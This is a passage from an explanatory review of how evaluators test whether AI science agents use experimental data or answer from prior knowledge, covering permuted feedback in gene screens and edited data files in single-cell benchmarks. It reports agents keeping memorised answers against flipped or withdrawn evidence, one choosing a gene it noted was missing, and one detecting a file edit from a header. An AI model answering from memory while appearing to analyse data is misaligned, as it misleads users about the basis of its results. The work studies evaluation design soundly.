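The warning must not reveal the answer either. A model told that the labels are reversed can score perfectly without examples by inverting its usual answers. A model told only that the laws may differ could still improve its score by avoiding textbook laws. Evaluators can prevent both shortcuts by mixing in tasks with ordinary labels or laws and using the same wording for every task.

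Another approach is to make changes that an expert would find believable. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) creates variants of published formulas that respect the scientific constraints of each problem. One variant takes a law for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake and adds a term for the energy that the waves lose with distance. Such a law gives a model little reason to reject the data. But a believable variant may give nearly the same predictions as the published formula, and the test then needs enough precise data to distinguish them.

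## Scrambling or hiding experimental results

An evaluator can also leave the background information intact and scramble or hide the experimental results. This test suits agents that choose their own experiments, because an agent that learns from its results should choose worse experiments once the results are false or missing.

Most of the evidence comes from searches for genes that affect some property of a cell. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and often only a few hundred of them matter for a given property. The agent picks a batch of genes, biologists switch each one off in separate cells and measure the effect, and the agent uses the results to pick the next batch. A gene whose effect passes a set threshold is a *hit*. In the studies described here, the results come from screens that biologists had already completed, so evaluators can repeat a search as often as they like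 and alter the results the agent sees.

### Permuted feedback

Suppose an agent has tested five genes from three families, A, B and C. The evaluator reassigns the five results at random and shows the agent the last two columns.

| Gene | True effect | True result | Permuted effect | Permuted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.4 | hit | 0.3 | miss |
| A2 | 2.1 | hit | 0.1 | miss |
| B1 | 0.3 | miss | 2.1 | hit |
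| B2 | 0.1 | miss | 0.4 | miss |
| C1 | 0.4 | miss | 2.4 | hit |

Both versions contain the same five numbers and two hits, so permuting the results breaks only the link between each gene and its result, and the prompt keeps its length, format and hit rate. An agent that learns from the data would probably test A3 next if it saw the true results, and B3 or C2 if it saw the permuted ones. An agent that relies on its prior would choose the same genes either way. Invented numbers would be a worse control because they could change the hit rate, and an agent might reasonably search more widely when hits are rare.

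Permuted feedback is misleading, not just uninformative. In a batch of 100 genes with 8 hits, a random permutation leaves about 85 labels correct, because most genes are misses before and after. But on average, fewer than one of the 8 genes marked as hits will be a real hit. An agent that trusts the labels will pursue false hits and may do worse than an agent with no results. The gap between true and permuted feedback therefore combines the benefit of true results with the harm of false ones, whereas comparing true feedback with hidden results measures only the benefit.

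### No gain from true results in BioDiscoveryAgent

The dispute began when *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent for this kind of search. In each round, a language model receives a description of the experiment and all earlier results, then writes a reflection, a research plan and a list of genes to test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five rounds of 128 genes, the agent found on average 21% more hits than the best conventional method on each dataset.

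Roohani and colleagues also tested where this success came from. They ran the agent on the IFNG dataset, which concerns an immune signal, for 30 rounds of 32 genes, giving it both the task description and the results, only the description, or only the results. The agent did best with both. With only the results, it started badly because it wasn't told what the experiment was for, but it eventually overtook the agent that had only the description.

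Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, reached the opposite conclusion using permuted feedback. (This is a different Gupta from the one in the coin-flip experiments.) They ran BioDiscoveryAgent without its optional search tools on five gene datasets, with five rounds of 128 choices, and permuted both the measured effects and the hit labels. The table shows the total number of hits, averaged over five runs. The last row comes from another comparison in the same paper and shows the result of choosing at random.

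| Model and feedback | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, permuted | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, permuted | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2 7B, true | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
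| Qwen2 7B, permuted | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 |
| Random choice | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 34.6 |

Across the datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 53.1 hits with true feedback and 54.1 with permuted feedback. The two small open models also did slightly better with permuted feedback. Gupta and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge, not adaptation to feedback, determined which genes the agents chose.

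This is convincing for Claude on IL2 and IFNG, where it found two and a half to three times as many hits as random choice and kept that advantage when the results were false. On the Sanchez dataset, however, Claude did no better than random choice even with true feedback, and Qwen2 was slightly worse than random choice on average. In these cases neither the model's knowledge nor the results helped.

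Comparing the agents with classical methods helps show whether the results contained information the agents could have used to improve. Gupta and colleagues tested two such methods, linear UCB and a Gaussian process. Both predict a gene's effect from the effects of similar genes and account for the uncertainty of each prediction. They received the language model's numerical representation of each gene but no description of the task, so they could do well only by learning from the results. On IL2, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits, compared with 39.4 for the agent with Llama, so the results contained information that the agent failed to use.

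The paper's claim that classical methods consistently win is too strong, though. The Gaussian process did worse than random choice on the other four datasets, so the claim depends on taking the better of the two methods each time. Even then, the agent with Llama won on Sanchez Down, by 43.6 to 42. The Gaussian process also got identical scores with Llama's and Qwen's gene representations, which is odd because the two models should represent genes differently. A later comparison in the paper, which seems to use another representation, provides better evidence. In that comparison, linear UCB found 110, 98, 51, 75 and 87 hits on the five datasets, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every one.

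Gupta and colleagues also propose a hybrid, in which the language model names five genes per round and a program fills the rest of the batch with their nearest untested neighbours. With Claude Sonnet 4, a version of this method found 179.4 hits on IL2, compared with 76 when random genes replaced the model's five. The model's choices therefore helped, but Gupta and colleagues never ran the hybrid with permuted results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's prior knowledge and how much from what it learned in earlier rounds.

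The permutation test has other limits. It covered only three models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini, which appeared in other comparisons. Gupta and colleagues also could not reproduce the original scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Sanchez they got 31.6 hits instead of the original 60.7, possibly because the model had since changed. They describe language models as "insensitive to feedback", but they counted hits and did not compare which genes the agent chose. The false results could have changed many of those choices without changing the number of hits.

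### A gain from true results on cell images

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (March 2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues challenged this conclusion with 800 simulated searches. Their data come from Cell Painting, a method that stains parts of a cell with six fluorescent dyes and uses software to measure the cell's appearance. From about 8,000 genes, the agent chose 100 in each of ten rounds. It looked for hits, meaning genes whose removal significantly changed a target feature, such as the brightness of one stain in the nucleus. Only 1–2% of genes were hits. They ran every condition ten times on each of ten target features.

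| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Permuted results | not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, more measurements and a list of hypotheses | not tested | 31.4 |

Scores are average hits per search, and random choice scored 11.0. Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.4 with no results, 29.3 with true results and 18.4 with permuted results. The difference between no results and permuted results could be chance. True results beat permuted ones on all ten features, by between 3.5 and 30.6 hits. The average gap of 10.9 hits combines a benefit of 8.9 from true results and a possible harm of 2.0 from permuted ones.

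The paper's headline figure of 53.4% more discoveries with feedback is for the agent in the last row, which also saw how genes affected other features of the cell and kept a written list of hypotheses from round to round. The permuted control used the simpler agent, so the fair comparison is between that agent's 29.3 hits with true results and its 18.4 with permuted results. The simpler agent found about 44% more hits with true results than with no results.

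Even that 44% may not be due to feedback alone, because the two conditions used different instructions. The prompt for the agent with results named several promising gene families, including CHD, KMT, TAF and POLR, while the prompt for the agent without results gave only general categories. Wainrib and colleagues describe one search of each kind in detail. In the first round, before either agent had any results, the agent with the more specific prompt found 8 hits, 4 of them in the named families, and the other found 5. The final totals were 35 and 28, so 3 of the 7 extra hits came before any feedback. This is only one pair of searches, but it makes the permuted control the better baseline, since that agent had the same instructions as the agent with true results.

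The same search shows how the results can help. In round 6, the agent happened to test KLK4, one of a family of protein-cutting enzymes, and got a hit. In round 8 it tested ten more KLK genes, and three (30%) were hits, compared with about 2% expected from random choice. Testing relatives of a hit often failed too. After one hit in the TRIM family, the agent tested 20 more TRIM genes and found no hits.

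This kind of learning needs both results and background. The KLK4 result is useful because the name, or the model's knowledge of biology, connects it with KLK7 and KLK10. The agent resembles the earlier Agent B, whose background and data reinforce each other. The program around the model also helped by counting the most common name prefixes among the hits and putting them in the prompt, with instructions to exploit them. The gain is good evidence that the whole system used its results, but weaker evidence that the model would have found this strategy by itself.

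### Which models showed the effect

The effect was clear only in Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet 4.5, true results raised the average by 1.7 hits, which was not statistically significant, and helped on only five of the ten features. The abstract reports this gain as 0.8, but the averages in the paper give 1.7. Wainrib and colleagues did not run permuted feedback with Sonnet 4.5 or test any other company's models.

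They conclude that learning from feedback emerges only above a threshold of capability. One of their own measurements suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Sonnet 4.5 wasted nearly half of its tests by proposing genes that weren't available. The prompt listed the available genes, but when Sonnet 4.5 had results to work with, 45% of its proposals were not on the list, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's unlisted proposals were usually real genes from sensible families that this screen didn't include, and the program replaced them with random genes.

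Results raised the hit rate among Sonnet 4.5's own valid choices from about 2.5% to 3.1%, by a rough calculation that subtracts the hits expected from the random replacements. Part of that rise may reflect the smaller number of valid choices, since an agent that makes fewer choices can keep to the most promising genes. On one feature, Sonnet 4.5 also improved from 21.1 hits to 31.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.5 could apparently learn something from its results but often failed to turn what it learned into a valid experiment. Wainrib and colleagues rightly add that the newer model may also have better biological knowledge or handle long prompts better, so the drop in invalid proposals may not explain the whole improvement.

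### Hiding which genes were hits

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, September 2026) tested a wider range of models by hiding the hit labels. The data come from screens that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to switch genes off or increase their activity. On each of 20 screens, the agent tested 100 genes per round for ten rounds. In one condition it saw which of its earlier genes were hits, and in the other it saw the same list of tested genes with a note that the labels were not shown. Without the list, an agent might repeat old choices, and its score would then fall for a reason unrelated to learning.

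The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for invented gene names and missing answers.

| Model | Labels shown | Labels hidden | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 14% |

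All five models did better with the labels, so the effect is not limited to Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the gains are small. Even without labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many hits as random choice. The scores have no margins of error and all five models were tested on the same 20 screens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

The labels contained much more information than the language models used. Edwards and colleagues trained a small neural network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens to choose genes based on results. In one example, the labels from the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its fourth batch from 7 to 11. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the score was 5.67, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone. Some of that improvement comes from prior knowledge AssayFormer gained from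 the earlier screens, but the fourth-batch example shows that it also made good use of the new labels.

Two features of the experiment may have kept the language models' gains small. Edwards and colleagues instructed the models to "use only your knowledge of biology", which could easily discourage a model from relying on the results. Wainrib and colleagues instead prompted the agent to look for relatives of successful genes. Edwards and colleagues also included a screen in the test set only if the best language model could already predict some of its hits from the description. This excludes the screens on which prior knowledge fails, where an agent would most need experimental results.

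Hiding labels also removes the hit rate from the prompt, whereas permuting them preserves it. An agent might use the hit rate to decide whether to change strategy, so a small part of the gain from labels could come from general information about how the search is going.

### Reacting to results and benefiting from them

Counting hits shows whether results helped an agent, but it can miss responses that brought no benefit. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, measured the response itself. Their agent, run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 20 attempts to tune a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system such as a fluid changes over time. In each attempt, the agent chose twelve settings, including the learning rate and how many steps ahead the network was trained to predict, and then saw how large the network's errors were.

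Chan and Mora Jimenez took records of 18 finished searches and went back to an early, a middle and a late decision in each. They reassigned the error scores among the settings the agent had already tried and asked the agent again for its next proposal. Because a model's proposals vary even when the prompt is identical, and any edit to a prompt may affect the output, they also ran a control. It rewrote the scores in scientific notation, so that 0.0129 became 1.29e-2, without changing which score belonged to which attempt.

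In all 18 searches, reassigning the scores moved the next proposal further from the original than the control did, based on the median of the three decisions. The typical difference was about as large as switching one of the twelve settings to another option. The number of practice steps changed in 50% of proposals, compared with 14% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Rewriting the scores in scientific notation altered more characters than the reassignment did but had no overall effect, so the agent was evidently responding to which attempt had done well.

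This doesn't show that the response was sensible or useful, as Chan and Mora Jimenez point out. They asked for one new proposal at each decision and did not continue the search, so it is unknown whether the false scores would have led to a worse network. The agent beat random search in all 36 matched comparisons, but its first proposal, made before it had any scores, was typically already better than 92% of random ones. Much of its success could therefore come from the prior, even though its later proposals depended on feedback.

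Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested whether an agent benefits from revising its decisions as new data arrive. Their agent, run by Claude Opus 5, improved a program that predicts how well variants of a protein work. It could change the program's features, its training, and the method for selecting new variants to measure. Each search began with 96 measurements and added 96 in each of six rounds. Zeng and Luo compared an agent that revised its decisions every round with one that made a single recommendation in the first round, after which the program kept those settings and retrained on the new data.

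Across 36 protein datasets, repeated feedback had no detected advantage over a single recommendation. The share of the best variants that the program identified was 0.391 with repeated feedback, 0.390 with a single recommendation, and 0.349 without adjustment. The 95% interval for the difference between the two agents runs from −0.012 to +0.013, so repeated feedback could still add up to about a third of the gain over the unadjusted program. Zeng and Luo say they have not shown the two agents to be equivalent. The program ranked all variants slightly less well with repeated feedback than with a single recommendation, but that difference could also be due to chance.

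The single recommendation came when 96 measurements were already available, so the experiment tests whether more rounds of feedback help, not whether feedback helps at all. It also doesn't show whether the agent responded to later results. The agent may have changed its settings often and gained nothing, because it could judge them only by how well the program predicted existing measurements. How closely that accuracy matched performance on new variants depended on which variants the agent had chosen to measure.

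### Why the studies disagree

Sample size is probably not the main reason Wainrib and colleagues found an effect that Gupta and colleagues missed, although Wainrib and colleagues suggest that their larger sample helped. Across the five datasets that Gupta and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of one fewer hit with true feedback than with permuted feedback. If the datasets are treated as a random sample, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 fewer hits to 3 more. Even 3 more hits would be an improvement of less than 6%, whereas Sonnet 4.6 found 59% more hits with true results than with permuted ones. Five datasets can't rule out a small benefit, but they would very likely have revealed one as large as Sonnet 4.6's.

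The agents probably did have room to improve. Linear UCB beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all five gene datasets by learning from results, and AssayFormer made good use of labels on the CRISPR screens. In the protein study, Zeng and Luo checked this by trying many configurations afterwards on 672 randomly selected measurements. When they chose among these configurations with the same kind of guide that was available to the agent, the ranking improved over the default settings in 32 of the 36 datasets. A better program was therefore available, at least with randomly selected data.

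Model strength explains some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues tested models from 2024, two of them very small, and Wainrib and colleagues saw a large change between two versions of Claude. But in the CRISPR study, the labels added about 0.3 to the score of each of the five models, from Qwen3.6-27B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while scores without labels ranged from 2.32 to 4.38. The stronger of these 2026 models knew more about which genes to try but did not gain more from the results. If a model must reach a certain strength to learn from results, all five probably have.

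The task and the instructions seem at least as important. On the cell images, true results helped most when hits came in families, because one hit then pointed to several others. The feature with the largest gain rose from 12.5 hits with permuted results to 43.1 with true ones, while another rose only from 17.7 to 21.2. The prompt drew attention to these families. The IL2 data also contained patterns that a program could exploit using similarities between genes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently didn't.

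The number of rounds may also help explain the disagreement, though this possibility has received little attention. With five rounds, an agent has only four chances to act on its results. Wainrib and colleagues gave their agent nine chances, and the advantage of seeing results grew as the search went on. In their ablation, Roohani and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 chances on the IFNG dataset, and results did help. Gupta and colleagues used the same model and dataset with four chances and found no benefit. One of these two experiments withheld the results while the other permuted them, and the model may have changed in between. Still, the strength of the model can't easily explain why the findings differ.

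None of these studies varied the number of rounds while holding the model, dataset and instructions fixed. A direct test would run Claude Sonnet 4.6 on IL2 and IFNG with the same total number of genes, split into either 5 or 30 rounds, and with true, permuted or hidden results. It should also record which genes the agent chooses, because the agent could change its choices in response to the results without finding more hits.

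## Editing the evidence behind individual answers

Suppose an agent answers 95 of 100 questions correctly with the data and 80 without it. It may have recalled 80 answers and worked out 15 from the data, or worked out all 95 from the data, including 80 it could have recalled. The two totals can't distinguish these cases. Neither can a comparison of true and permuted feedback, which also measures a difference between totals. To test a particular answer, an evaluator has to change the evidence behind it and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with AI agents that analyse biological data. Their method grew out of simpler tests in which evaluators hid part of the input.

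### Hidden premises, passages and images

In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that never saw the premises. Although the hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough, the classifier labelled 69% of the pairs correctly on SNLI, a large dataset on which always choosing the most common label scores 34%. It did better than that strategy on six of ten datasets.

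Part of the cause was how people had written the hypotheses. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradicting hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "not" is a clue that the hypothesis contradicts the premise, whatever the premise is.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the same kind of test on questions about a passage. They assigned passages or questions at random instead of deleting them, which kept the format intact. On a test built from children's books, a model without the right passage filled in 55.7% of missing verbs correctly, compared with 52.5% for a model that had it. On questions about CNN news stories, accuracy was 25.6% with the question alone and 77.8% with the full input. In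 an early use of anonymisation, the CNN dataset's creators had replaced the names in the stories with codes. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that this prevented models from relying on what they had learned about particular people and places.

Language models can still answer some questions correctly when even more of the input is removed. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the answer options, without the question, scored higher in 11 of 12 tests than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding, and four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy.

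A no-data baseline also depends on the prompt and the questions. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested open models on a benchmark designed to resist guessing. The models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it.

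An evaluator might discard every question that a model can answer without the data. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models and removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. The models probably got many of these right by guessing. If a question has five options and three models guess independently, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining questions in one microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter seems to have kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the remaining questions weren't a neutral test of vision.

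### What a model can do and what it does

A high no-data score shows that a model could answer without the data, but not that it ignores the data when it has them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models do this. They chose premise-hypothesis pairs that a program could label correctly with little or no use of the premise, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is in a green field, and in the edited one, she is in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label after the edit.

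RoBERTa, a language model trained on the full pairs, labelled about three quarters of the edited pairs correctly, so it had learned to use the premise even though it could often have found the right label without it. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on pairs that they had changed from "neither" to "implies". The claim in their title is also too general, because a broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on shortcuts in part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset.

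Low no-data scores can also mislead. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, where only the two words together reveal the label. A model given just one of the sentences can do no better than chance, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either.

### Two agents with the same transcript

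Zhang and Li call an answer *evidence-grounded* if it responds correctly to three kinds of edit. It should stay the same when an edit leaves the evidence intact, change or come with a warning when an edit removes the evidence, and switch to the answer that the new data support when an edit reverses the evidence.

They then state the proposition that, for any transcript and answer an agent produces on the original data, there are two agents that would produce the same transcript and answer but respond differently to some edit of that data. A grader that sees only the transcript, the answer and the answer key therefore can't determine whether the answer is evidence-grounded.

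Let E be the original data and F a flipped version that supports a different answer. Suppose an agent has produced transcript t and answer a on E. Let agent P produce t and a on E, and give the newly supported answer on F. Let agent Q behave exactly like P on E, but still answer a on F. Q can tell E from F because the analysis gives different results on them. On E, the grader receives the same t, a and key for both agents, so it must give them the same score, even though only P follows the evidence on F. The score on E therefore can't show which agent is grounded, and repeating the run on E doesn't help, because Q behaves like P there every time.

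The proposition holds only if the agent looked at something the edit would change, a condition Zhang and Li leave out. An agent that never opens the data file can't respond to an edit inside it, and its transcript shows that it never opened the file. The proof also doesn't establish how common agents like Q are. But Q need not be contrived, because an agent that runs a proper analysis and then answers from memory behaves the same way, and nobody will notice as long as its memory matches the data.

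### Three edits to the data files

Most of the questions come from BAISBench, which Luo, Jia and colleagues built from 41 published studies of gene activity in individual cells (*Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*, 2026). Its discovery test has 193 multiple-choice questions, each with the data from its source study and a short background text.

Luo and colleagues had already checked for answers that didn't depend on the data. Without any dataset, accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. They then paired each question with an unrelated dataset and kept the instruction to answer from the data. Accuracy dropped substantially, and the systems often reported that they had too little information. Luo and colleagues concluded that the instruction "effectively enforces data-dependent reasoning". This is too strong, because an agent that gets a question about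 tendons and a dataset about eyes can easily notice the mismatch and decline to answer. The same agent might still answer from memory when the dataset looks right.

Zhang and Li made edits that are much harder to notice.

| Edit | Change to the data | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Shuffle the order of cells and genes, rename cells and donors | Keep the answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete the gene in question, remove a comparison group, or make the candidate groups equal | Change the answer or state that the data can't decide |
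| Flipped | Swap two genes' values, move a gene's activity to another cell type, or thin out a cell population | Give the newly supported answer |

Before running the agents, the researchers registered a reference statistic for each question, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a given gene. They then recomputed it on every version of the files. A harmless edit had to leave the result unchanged, a withdrawal had to remove the support for any answer, and a flip had to make the statistic favour one particular alternative. Registering the statistic in advance kept the researchers from later choosing one that suited the agents' answers.

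Only 22 of the 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer. In one, two cell types were tied, and in another, a relevant gene was missing from the files. Four failures in 22 is a high rate, given that an expert had reviewed the BAISBench questions to check that the data could answer them. In ordinary use of the benchmark, an agent that follows the data can lose credit on such questions, while one that remembers the published paper gets full marks.

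The edited files also had to contain no trace of the editing. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name in the header of a compressed file. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li therefore passed every file, edited or original, through the same program, which removed the summaries and standardised the headers so that differences in format could not reveal which files they had edited.

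### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine the responses in a measure called *evidence-grounded accuracy* (EGA). If W is the version with the evidence withdrawn and F the flipped version, EGA is the share of cases in which all three conditions hold:

1. answer(E) = the official answer
2. answer(W) ≠ answer(E), or the agent states that W does not support an answer
3. answer(F) = the newly supported answer

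A stricter variant accepts only the explicit statement in the second condition. Harmless edits don't enter the formula and serve as a separate check. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed a similar rule, under which a model gets credit only if it answers every edited version of an item correctly. EGA extends the idea to cases where the data no longer support any answer.

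For example, one BAISBench question asks which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. It is highest for PECAM1, which is also the official answer. The withdrawal deletes PECAM1 from the data, and the flip swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 looks like the endothelial marker.

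| Runs | Original and harmless | Withdrawn | Flipped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning | PAX7 | yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 of 3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | no |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | no |

Accuracy on this question is 16 out of 16, but EGA is 3 out of 16. When PECAM1 was deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene was not in the dataset's gene list and chose it anyway as "the only option left". BAISBench gives this answer full credit.

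The agents' answers are partly defensible because the question was which gene *was used*, and editing a file doesn't change what the original researchers did. PECAM1 is arguably still the correct answer in all four versions. Asking "Which gene marks endothelial cells in these data?" would have been a fairer test.

### Results on 18 single-cell questions

Zhang and Li ran three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI, programs that let a model write and run code. They also ran Claude Sonnet 5 in Biomni, an agent built for biomedical research. Each agent attempted every version of each question three times, except Biomni, which attempted each version once. The agents had no web access and started each run from scratch.

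| Agent | Score with data | Score without data | Score after withdrawal | Follows the flip | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 72% | 67% | 39% |

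The three Claude Code agents averaged 95% with the data, 83% without it and 41% on EGA. These 18 questions may be unusually easy to answer from memory. *HeurekaBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered only 53% of BAISBench questions without data, though the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

The Claude agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases after harmless edits, the same rate as when Zhang and Li reran the original version. So when their answers changed after the other edits, the agents were mostly responding to the evidence.

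When the evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents still scored 77%. In 35% of these runs they said that the question could not be answered from the data, but in 84% of those they gave the official answer anyway. When the evidence was flipped, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar tendency with images edited to contradict expectations. In many of its tests, when models were wrong, they gave the expected answer much more often than an ambiguous or noncommittal one.

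Zhang and Li use the two edits to sort the correct answers into patterns.

| | Follows the flip | Keeps the old answer after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the withdrawal | derived | reacts to withdrawal only |
| Does not react to the withdrawal | eliminated | recalled |

For the Claude agents, fewer than half of the correct answers were classed as derived, about a fifth as eliminated and about a fifth as recalled. The rest either changed only when the evidence was withdrawn, or were replaced by a third option or no answer after the flip.

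An "eliminated" answer can depend heavily on the data. An agent that measures three genes, finds that none fits and chooses the missing fourth has used the data to rule out the alternatives. Zhang and Li explain that the withdrawal removes the evidence for the official answer but not the evidence against the others. Under EGA, such an agent gets no credit unless it adds a warning, so EGA underestimates how often agents use data. It can also overestimate this, because any change of answer after a withdrawal earns credit, even an unexplained switch to a wrong option.

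The labels also describe an agent's behaviour on a question better than they describe a single answer, because the original, withdrawn and flipped versions are separate runs and the same model can respond differently each time. On the tendon question, GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same original answer three times, but it followed the flip twice and ignored it once, so two of those answers count as eliminated and the third as recalled.

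The agents ranked very differently on EGA than on accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol answered every original question correctly and had the lowest EGA. Haiku's EGA was higher partly because it changed its answer after withdrawals without giving a warning. On the strict measure, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%, and the order was still inverted. But with only six agents, the correlation between the two rankings (−0.54) was not statistically significant. The 95% intervals for following flips also overlap widely, at 52–91% for Haiku and 30–74% for Sonnet. The results are good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to how agents respond to changed evidence, but weak evidence that less accurate models respond better.

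### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore a flip because it can't analyse the data well enough to see it, or because it already favours another answer. Zhang and Li separated these explanations by combining the flip with anonymisation. In ten of the tasks, they replaced every gene name in the data, question, options and background text with a code such as G21386. The reference statistic still supported the same options. The table gives the averages for the three Claude models.

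| Measure | With gene names | With codes |
|---|---|---|
| Score with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Score without data | 87% | 27% |
| Follows the flip | 58% | 93% |
| Score after withdrawal | 79% | 52% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The first two rows form a four-cell comparison, where either the names or the data alone are nearly enough. When the flip made the names and the data disagree, the agents followed the data in 58% of runs.

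Poor analysis can't easily explain the other 42%. When codes replaced the names, the same models analysed the same edited values and followed the flip in 93% of runs. The codes didn't make the analysis easier, and the names should, if anything, have made the files easier to understand. Most plausibly, the models could read the flipped evidence in both cases but often preferred what they already knew when they knew from the names what to expect. Replacing names with codes also raised the rate for the GPT models, from 53% to 93% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 53% to 87% for GPT-5.6-Terra.

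This doesn't show whether the models overlooked the data or distrusted them. An agent that sees real gene names can notice that a result is biologically strange, which it can't do with a label like G21386. In one flip, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene known from the rod cells of the eye, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found that the gene was most active in cones, decided that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. Zhang and Li object that agents apply such scepticism only to evidence that contradicts the expected answer, but Sonnet was right that the values were in the wrong place.

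Zhang and Li give two reasons to doubt that justified distrust explains most of the failures. In most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed biologically ordinary flips, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%) than flips in general (61%).

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Two of the seven tasks about proportions allow another valid analysis that may lead to a different answer. In the other five, the Claude agents followed the flip in every run of four tasks and in no run of the fifth, for an average of 80%. The average was 58% in the 11 remaining tasks, where the flip changes gene activity. Five tasks are too few to settle the matter, but plausibility may have made a considerable difference.

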